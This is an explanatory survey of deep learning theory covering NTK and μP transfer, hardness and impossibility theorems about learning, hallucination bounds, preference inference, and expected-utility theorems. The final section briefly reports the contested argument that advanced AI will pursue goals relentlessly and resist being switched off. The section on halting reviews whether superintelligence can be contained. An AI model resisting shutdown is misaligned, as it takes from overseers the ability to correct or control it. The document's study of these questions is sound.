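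*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for the cause of displacement in the KL penalty. It considers penalties that average a function *f*(*t*) over the reference policy's answers, where *t* is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The paper proves that avoiding displacement requires an *f* whose lowest point is at *t* = 1 or above. The usual form of the KL penalty does not meet this condition, because it has *f*(*t*) = *t* ln *t*, which is lowest at about 0.37. SquaredPO, which replaces it with a penalty that does, reduced displacement in the paper's experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and its theorem concerns the best possible policy rather than the path that training takes towards it.

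## Infinite-width limits and the transfer of training settings

The training algorithms Adam, PPO and DPO all have settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers usually choose by trial and error. When a model takes months to train, they can run very few trials. They can tune a small model instead, but its best settings are often bad for a large one. A widely used rule for converting a small model's settings to suit a large one came from theorists who studied idealised networks of infinite width.

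### Why sums over many units are predictable

A network's width *N* is the number of units in each hidden layer. The starting weights are random, so a single unit is unpredictable, but sums over many units behave regularly. If each unit contributes +1 or −1 at random, the average of 10,000 contributions is typically within about 0.01 of zero. If the sum is divided by √*N* instead of *N*, the result has a typical size of 1 at any width and follows a distribution close to a bell curve. Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which also describes real gases.

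In 1994 Radford Neal used this regularity to describe the outputs of very wide networks with random weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the description to training. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes the output at any input *x* by about

−*η*[*K*(*x*, *x*₁)*e*₁ + … + *K*(*x*, *x*ₙ)*e*ₙ],

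where *e*ᵢ is the prediction minus the target on training example *i*. *K*(*x*, *x*′) is the dot product of two gradients, those of the output at *x* and at *x*′ with respect to all the weights. It measures how much a correction at *x*′ also changes the prediction at *x*.

This formula holds for any network, but *K* normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in a suitably scaled network, *K* stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. It then depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights. Training becomes a kernel method, like those covered by the representer theorem, and the loss is convex in the network's outputs, though not in the weights.

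For example, if two training inputs each have *K* = 1 with themselves and *K* = 0.5 with each other, the average of their errors shrinks at rate 1.5 and the difference between them at rate 0.5. After a training time of 2 (learning rate times number of steps), 5 per cent of the average and 37 per cent of the difference remain. If noise mostly affects the slow directions, stopping early avoids fitting it.

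### 1/√*N* or 1/*N*

The result depends on how the network's output is scaled. A network with one hidden layer and a single input computes

*f*(*x*) = *s*[*v*₁*σ*(*u*₁*x*) + … + *v*_N *σ*(*u*_N *x*)],

where all the weights *u* and *v* start with a typical size of 1 and *s* is a fixed multiplier. The kernel limit uses *s* = 1/√*N*. The alternative, known as the mean-field limit, uses *s* = 1/*N* and a learning rate proportional to *N*. With 10,000 units, the typical sizes are roughly as follows:

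| | *s* = 1/√*N* | *s* = 1/*N* |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in each weight after one step | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in output after one step | 1 | 1 |

In the left column, 10,000 weights each move by 0.01 in a helpful direction. These movements, multiplied by *s* = 0.01, change the output by a total of 1, but each hidden unit responds almost exactly as before. In the right column, every unit changes substantially. Feature learning (change in a network's internal representations) therefore disappears in the kernel limit but remains in the mean-field limit. In 2018, several groups worked out the mean-field limit for networks with one hidden layer by tracking how the whole population of units moves instead of following each unit.

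### What the kernel limit proved

The kernel limit let theorists prove that non-convex training can converge. If *K* is positive definite, which means that every combination of errors shrinks at a rate above zero, the training error falls to zero. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer of finite width, but their theorem requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples that is about 10¹⁸ units, even ignoring the theorem's other factors. Later proofs reduced the required width.

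The limit also gave generalisation bounds. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) quotes one by Cao and Gu that is proportional to *L*√(*y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*/*n*), where *L* is the depth, *y* the list of labels and *n* the number of examples. In the example with two inputs, *y*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y* is 1.3 if the labels are 1 and 1, and 4 if they are 1 and −1. The bound is smaller when the labels suit the kernel, so it can be used to distinguish true labels from random ones. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits these results with reviving the study of kernel regression.

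Trained networks of ordinary width usually do better than their infinite-width kernels. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel for an infinitely wide convolutional network. It reached 77 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network, even when that network was trained without the usual aids. Simon and colleagues add that kernel theory often overestimates how much data a network needs.

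Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that the kernel limit also makes pretraining useless, because the features learned in it are no better for a new task than those of a random network. They tested this on Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from text. In the kernel limit, the numbers for American cities and states were essentially random, while an infinitely wide network that learned features separated the two groups. That network also beat finite ones on word analogies and on recognising characters from a few examples, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. Infinite width was therefore a reasonable idealisation, provided the limit was taken with a scaling that, unlike the kernel scaling, allowed the network to learn features.

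A network's behaviour depends on its output multiplier as well as its width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With a small output multiplier, the weights turned towards those of the three units. With a multiplier 300 times larger, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell. There is also evidence that the kernel description is approximately right for fine-tuning a language model, so the theory has some use there.

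### From a classification to μP

Yang and Hu classified the ways in which a deep network's multipliers, starting weights and learning rate can depend on its width. Apart from scalings under which training blows up or the output never changes, every scaling leads to either feature learning or a fixed kernel, but never both. Their proof covers multilayer perceptrons with certain smooth activation functions, trained for a time that does not grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

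The standard scaling in common software belongs to the kernel group once the learning rate is low enough to keep training stable. A network of width *N* that multiplies its input by *u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*_N *v*_N shows why. Under the standard scaling, each *u* is typically about 1 in size and each *v* about 1/√*N*. A gradient step with learning rate 1 adds *θu* to each *v* and *θv* to each *u*, where *θ* depends on the error. The new multiplier includes *θ*(*u*₁² + … + *u*_N²), which is about *θN*, so at width 10,000 one step can change the output by thousands.

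Dividing every learning rate by *N* prevents this, but the change in the *u* weights then contributes only about *θ*/*N*, so the input layer barely learns. Yang and Hu solved this with the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without a blow-up. Here, each *v* starts at a size of 1/*N*, and the learning rates are 1/*N* for *v* and *N* for *u*. Both layers then contribute about *θ* at any width. For networks with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

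The exponents differ for Adam, which already rescales gradients. When the width doubles, an engineer halves the learning rate of the hidden and output weights, keeps that of the input weights, and halves the scale of the initial output weights. Transformers also require dividing attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of its square root.

### Tune small, train large

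Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, turned this into a tuning method called μTransfer:

1. Set up the large model in μP.
2. Build a smaller version and search for its best settings.
3. Copy those settings to the large model and train it once.

The learning rate, its schedule and the scale of the starting weights transfer across widths. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer well, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The theory covers only changes in width, so Yang and colleagues relied on experiments for depth, batch size and length of training.

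"Tensor Programs V" reports a test on multilayer perceptrons with widths from 256 to 8,192, trained on CIFAR-10. Across these widths, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten under the standard scaling but stayed nearly the same under μP. The paper also reports tuning a model with 13 million parameters and transferring its settings to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The transferred settings gave better results than the published ones, and the search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

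The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, and tuning it cost 7 per cent as much as training the large one. Some of the results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| | 6.7 billion, μTransfer | 6.7 billion, original settings, retrained | 13 billion, original GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
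| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| Choosing a passage's ending (HellaSwag), no worked examples | 72.0 | 66.7 | 70.9 |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA), no worked examples | 73.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 81.3 |

Across all the tests, the μTransfer model was about as good as the model twice its size. But two other differences confound its comparison with the retrained model. The retrained model mistakenly used an older way of representing word positions. The μTransfer model also needed 32-bit arithmetic to avoid divergence, while the retrained one used 16-bit. The experiment shows that the method works at this scale, but not how much of the gain came from μP.

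Several developers have since reported using μP, including Cerebras for some of its Cerebras-GPT models in 2023, Microsoft for Phi-3-small in 2024, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute for Falcon-H1 in 2025. In 2025 Meta said it had set Llama 4's learning rates and starting weights with its own transfer method, MetaP, but gave few details. Other developers choose these settings without μP. In 2024 DeepSeek fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size to the results of small runs, much as engineers fit scaling laws.

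### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

The limit does not fully explain this success. If the small model were wide enough to behave like an infinite one, it would predict as well as the large model, and there would be no reason to train the large one. The best settings must therefore stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. Yang and colleagues called this a puzzle and did not solve it.

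Curvature may partly explain why the best learning rate transfers across widths under μP. In 2024 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that under μP the largest curvature of the loss stays almost the same across widths for much of training, even though the loss differs. The largest curvature limits the usable learning rate, so the best rate should also be similar across widths. In 2025 Soufiane Hayou proved, for networks with only linear layers, that the best learning rate under μP approaches a fixed, non-zero value as width grows.

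Other experiments suggest that μP is less special than the theory implied. Yang and colleagues had argued that only μP should allow transfer across width. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and found that every scaling they tried allowed transfer if each layer had a suitable learning rate. With such rates, the standard scaling did better than μP. In 2025 Atli Kosson and colleagues reported that μP's assumptions about how updates line up with a layer's inputs hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay kept the updates consistent across widths, and a longer warm-up of the learning rate could largely replace μP. The theory led engineers to a good method but probably doesn't fully explain why it works.

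Depth needs its own scaling rule. In a network with shortcut connections, each layer adds something to a running total. If 100 layers add independent amounts of size 1, the total is about 10, which suggests dividing each contribution by the square root of the depth. If the amounts all point in the same direction, the total is 100, which suggests dividing by the depth itself. Theorists have worked out both limits, which lead to different trained networks. In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues found that dividing by the depth gave better transfer in transformers and saved 12 to 34 per cent of the computation compared with earlier rules. Simon and colleagues still consider it unclear which limit matters more.

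### The case for "learning mechanics"

μP is a leading example in Simon and colleagues' case for a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, such as the loss or the largest curvature, and researchers would judge it by how well its predictions match experiments. Many theorists already assume that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues say what would refute this assumption, namely a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide.

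When critics object that decades of theory have produced little, some defenders of deep learning theory answer that successful deep networks are recent. They also argue that language models are not too complicated for theory, because a theory of one component can be useful before anyone understands the whole.

In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that the field had mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers had told him its theories were no help with language models. He accepted μP as an exception but noted that people could also find such rules by experiment or from toy models. The network with weights *u* and *v* above is one such model, and it gives the right exponents without the classification theorem. But the theorem came first, and Yang and colleagues say that the infinite-width limit prompted them to look for transfer across width.

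In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, posted three days later, Chan partly retracted the criticism. Chan had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but further reading showed that it built on years of work, including studies at Google of how signals pass through random networks. Chan now credited this work with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments had confirmed. Chan still held the larger claim that no theory explained why large networks generalise or which features they learn, and added in the comments that μP by itself has little relevance to safety.

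Simon and colleagues propose the harder test of predicting a scaling law's exponents before training any models. They concede that no current theory can reliably do this in realistic settings.

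## Hardness and impossibility theorems about learning machines

Hardness and impossibility theorems set limits on what any learning program can do, whereas infinite-width theory is meant to predict what typical networks do. People have used these limits to argue that training neural networks is hopeless, that children must be born knowing some grammar, and that human-level AI is out of reach.

Many of the proofs use a reduction, which translates every instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the learning task. An efficient program that always solved the learning task would then solve the hard problem efficiently too, so no such program can exist. The proof does not show that the instances engineers meet in practice are hard.

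"Hard" usually means NP-hard. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes impractically long on some instances. A fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them. For an undecidable problem, no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### Training a three-unit network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden threshold units and an output unit that fires only if both hidden units fire. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete.

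Their starting point was a puzzle called set splitting. Given some objects and a list of groups of them, can we divide the objects into two teams so that no group falls entirely within one team? With objects A, B and C and the groups AB and BC, we can put B on its own. If AC is also a group, no division works. To translate the puzzle, give the network one input per object and these examples:

| Inputs switched on | Correct answer |
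|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Any single object | No |
| All the objects in a listed group | Yes |

For each single object, at least one hidden unit must reject it, and that unit's number gives the object's team. Suppose a whole group is on the first team. The first unit accepts the empty input, whose total is zero, so its threshold must be negative. It rejects each object in the group, so each object's weight is at or below that threshold. Because the threshold is negative, the sum of the weights is also at or below it, and the unit wrongly rejects the group. The network can therefore fit the examples only if a valid division exists, and any valid division gives suitable weights.

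The theorem assumes hard thresholds, a fixed and tiny network, arbitrary examples and a perfect fit. Engineers dropped these conditions by using smooth units, accepting a low loss and making networks larger than necessary. Blum and Rivest had themselves shown that switching to a more powerful network can make training easy. If the output unit computes XOR of the two hidden units, training is still hard. But a single threshold unit that receives products of pairs of inputs can compute the same functions, and its weights are easy to find. By 2016 ordinary gradient descent was fitting large networks even to random labels.

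### Learning a language from correct sentences

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem is about a learner that receives only grammatical sentences from an unknown language and guesses a grammar after each one. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, but every sentence in the language must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if its guesses settle permanently on a correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

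The proof uses an adversary who chooses the order in which the learner sees the sentences. Let the infinite language consist of the sentences *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on. The adversary repeats *s*₁ until the learner guesses the language whose only sentence is *s*₁, which it must eventually do because that language is in the class. The adversary then repeats *s*₂ until the learner guesses the language containing only *s*₁ and *s*₂, and continues in this way. Every sentence of the infinite language appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

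Many linguists and psychologists cited the theorem as evidence that children are born with knowledge of grammar. It does show that a learner needs some help, but the help can come from how the sentences are chosen. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner can identify a broad class of probabilistic grammars if the sentences are random samples from the grammar. Language models, which learn mostly from acceptable sentences, now write grammatically in many languages. They approximate the probabilities of sentences and don't have to identify an exact grammar.

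In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but asked the learner only to produce new correct sentences. They proved that a learner can do this for any list of candidate languages, even an infinite one. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or leave out part of the language.

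### Is hallucination inevitable?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucinating. Their proof resembles Putnam's argument against computable predictors. They list all the models, at every stage of training, and all possible inputs. They then define the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's output, and so on, so every model makes at least one mistake. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats this diagonal argument and concludes that even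 the largest and best-trained model will hallucinate on some queries.

The proof constructs its "correct" answers from the models' own outputs, not from facts about things like chemistry or birthdays. A model can also make mistakes on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong very rarely. If the inputs in the list have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a model that is wrong on every input after the twentieth has an error rate of about one in a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the impossibility theorem, but also proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations arbitrarily rare.

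Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, adds that real inputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination. Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, because the future may differ from the past and a machine that answered only from memory would be useless. For example, a machine told that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. Xu's argument is a good reason to expect some mistakes from any learner, including a person, but it doesn't estimate how many.

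### Facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues prove a more informative theorem, which gives a rate of error for ordinary facts. It concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The proof is a reduction from a classification problem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half chosen at random from *F* plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*F*. If it sorts a share *e* of the pile wrongly, the share of falsehoods in its own writing is at least

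2*e* − *V*/*F* − *δ*,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

Both kinds of sorting mistake make the model write falsehoods. When it accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with probability above 1/*F*. When it rejects true statements, the probability those statements had in the training data must go to other rejected statements. Few of these are true, and each true one can receive at most 1/*F*, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. Training on text tends to make *δ* small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down.

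No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model cannot sort correct dates from wrong ones for people whose birthdays it has never seen. How often it errs depends on how often such people come up. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people who appear only once, the next mention has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone new. A base model that gives dates as often as its training text does will give a date for this person too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

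With 99 per cent probability, the error rate is at least the share of training examples that are facts seen once, minus the sum of *δ*, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. If 20 per cent of 100 million examples are facts seen once and *δ* is zero, the model is wrong at least about 18 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions.

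The theorem fits a familiar pattern in which large models make more errors on obscure facts than on well-known ones. They rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, but when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The theorem permits this because the program has a large *δ*. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

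"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that graders should give 1 point for a correct answer, give 0 for abstaining and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with 80 per cent confidence in its answer would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

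There is little sign that the main benchmarks have changed. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Kalai and colleagues had argued, however, that separate tests like this one would not be enough. In November 2026 Anthropic still reported its Claude Fable 5.2 model's result on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks, as a simple percentage.

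### Human-level AI

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. It imagines an engineer who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and access to every possible learning method. The engineer only has to find a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

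The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. The problem is to decide, from samples of inputs and outputs, whether some small, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, given that one of the two is true. Anyone with a fast learner of the kind the engineer needs could run it on these samples and test the program it produces on fresh ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. The learner would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly.

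Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys". Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap. The proof requires a learner that works on any distribution a fast program can sample from, while the engineer needs one that works on human behaviour. Because the mathematics uses no facts about people, the same proof would show that recognising the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, although networks learned to do it in 2012, and would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

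Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound because real engineers have worse data than the imaginary engineer in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by demanding success on every distribution. Pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encryption, with pen and paper may not repair the proof, because the learning problem may become easy if the data include the written steps, and people cannot predict the output either if the data leave out a secret key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is achievable.

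Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion without a reduction. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can model only partially. Their main concept is ergodicity, the property that a process's average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round and has about half a per cent of the original stake left after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith infer that the data a model is used on will always differ from its training data, so a low training error guarantees nothing about how well the model will perform in use.

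Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a method can work without one. Image classifiers were less accurate on a rebuilt ImageNet test set, but they were still useful. Landgrebe and Smith also believe that the brain is a physical system that copes with non-ergodic surroundings, so non-ergodicity alone cannot rule out intelligent behaviour. They add that nobody could measure a brain well enough to simulate it, but engineers need only match its abilities.

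Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 programming problems that a strong model often failed. Some flaws caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training data.

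Results from 2026 count against this prediction. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture with a proof that no training text could have contained, and nine outside mathematicians verified it. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models handle unfamiliar environments, the best models scored below 1 per cent in March, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up in November. Machines still fall short of people in many kinds of work. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a professional on 41.3 per cent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the best agent had managed only 2.5 per cent a year earlier, and so large a rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed mathematical barrier.

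### Harmful programs and the halting problem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Given any supposed checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They showed that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. Such a checker could find out whether a harmless program *T* stops by checking a larger program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The larger program causes harm exactly when *T* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

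In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable in general, including whether a program ever prints the number 7. His theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that adds two numbers, prints the result and stops is harmless. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. They had designed the kernel to make the proof possible.

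Abstention helps here as it does with hallucination. A checker can approve the programs it can prove safe and answer "don't know" about the rest. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to approve a harmful one. A time limit also removes the undecidability, since simulating a program for a million steps shows what it does in those steps. The practical difficulties are defining harm in the physical world and proving anything useful about a huge trained network, and neither comes from the halting problem.

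### Preferences and irrationality

When people cannot write down what they want, a machine could try to infer it from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, even when the machine knows what a person would do in every situation.

A person's behaviour can be explained by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the person's policy.

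Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. At least four pairs explain this, the first two of which are Armstrong and Mindermann's:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | She judges from the cards that she will probably win, and picks the best action for her goal |
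| To let Bob win, because she wants to charm him | She judges from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, and picks the best action for her goal |
| To lose money | She judges from the cards that she will probably win, and picks the worst action for her goal |
| Nothing | She calls, whatever the rewards |

Watching more hands could separate the first two explanations, for example if Alice sometimes knew Bob's cards. But it could never separate the first from the third, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every action the same. The fourth explanation would also still fit if we extended it to "she follows exactly this policy, whatever the rewards". If the planner ignores rewards, any reward function fits any policy. An assistant that guessed the wrong reward function could do great damage. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half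 the largest possible loss.

In most of machine learning, a preference for simplicity is a remedy for no-free-lunch results, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. Every compatible pair of goals and planner generates the policy, so none can be much shorter than that. The pair "no goals, follow this policy" adds only a few instructions, and so does "every action Alice takes has value 1, and she maximises value". These useless explanations are therefore among the simplest. The pair that reverses Alice's true goals and planner is also about as simple as the true pair, since it only adds two minus signs. A few bits could decide which pair is simplest, but which one they favour may depend on the programming language. Counting running time as well as program length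 does not help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the useless ones, because it must specify how mistaken each choice is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to state the size of every such effect. Their claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the argument about reversed goals does not depend on it.

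The missing information has to come from what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people value or what counts as rational. Several kinds would be enough in principle:

- If people always choose what is best for them, their choices in a wide enough range of environments determine their rewards, apart from a harmless change of scale.
- If people are noisily rational, which means that they choose at random but favour better options in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then the frequencies of their choices reveal differences in value.
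- If people choose well in certain simple situations and want the same things elsewhere, an observer can learn their goals in the simple situations and treat departures from them as mistakes.
- If an observer can inspect the procedure that Alice follows and knows what its internal quantities stand for, it can check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

Noisy rationality is the usual choice, but it goes wrong when people's mistakes are systematic. If manipulative advertising makes someone buy a product repeatedly, a machine that assumes noisy rationality will infer that the person wants it. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance, with mixed results.

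Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Human writing is full of such judgements, and a language model can learn to imitate them. Treating those judgements as correct is also a normative assumption, though probably a better one than assuming that people are perfectly rational.

### When a theorem predicts a practical limit

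The theorems of Blum and Rivest, Gold, van Rooij and colleagues, and Alfonseca and colleagues are worst-case results about a learner or checker that must succeed on every member of a huge class. By contrast, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe affects every policy, and the theorem about facts seen once concerns ordinary facts in ordinary text. In these last two cases, the data lack the necessary information, so a faster computer or a better algorithm cannot supply it.

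Computational hardness can matter in practice too, if typical instances are hard. Cryptographers choose keys at random for this reason, and no language model can be expected to read a well-encrypted message without the key. Nobody has shown that typical problems of learning from speech, images or human behaviour are hard in this way.

The drawbacks of getting around a theorem also matter. Blum and Rivest's result can be avoided with a larger network, which only takes more computing time. A model that abstains, however, gives fewer answers, and an assistant that relies on a false assumption about human rationality may pursue the wrong goal without any sign of error in the data.

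## Theorems that represent rational agents as utility maximisers

A machine that infers a person's goals from behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. Economists usually assume that a rational person maximises expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Some AI safety researchers have used this theorem to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals relentlessly and resist being switched off. The prediction needs several further premises, and critics have disputed most of them.

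### Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write *X* ≽ *Y* if an agent likes lottery *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* if it strictly prefers *X*. The lottery *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
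| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in circles | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one keeps their order | If *X* ≻ *Y* and 0 < *p* < 1, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else | If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z* for some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 |

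The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function *u* gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can set the utility of the car at 1 and of nothing at 0. The axioms imply that some chance of a car is as good to the agent as a bicycle for sure. If that chance is 40 per cent, the bicycle's utility is 0.4. Suppose the agent must then choose between a 50 per cent chance of the bicycle and a 25 per cent chance of the car. The independence axiom implies that replacing the bicycle with a 40 per cent chance of the car makes no difference to the agent. The first lottery is therefore as good as a 20 per cent chance of the car, so the agent chooses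 the second. The lotteries' average utilities, 0.2 and 0.25, rank them the same way. The agent need not calculate these numbers, because they only summarise its preferences.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. If an agent would rather win $100 if it rains than if a fair coin lands heads, it treats rain as more than 50 per cent likely. If it also prefers betting on rain to betting on at least one head in two flips, it treats rain as more than 75 per cent likely. Under Savage's axioms, all such choices fit a single probability distribution and a single utility function. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts differ only when it rains, the agent's choice between them depends only on what they give when it rains.

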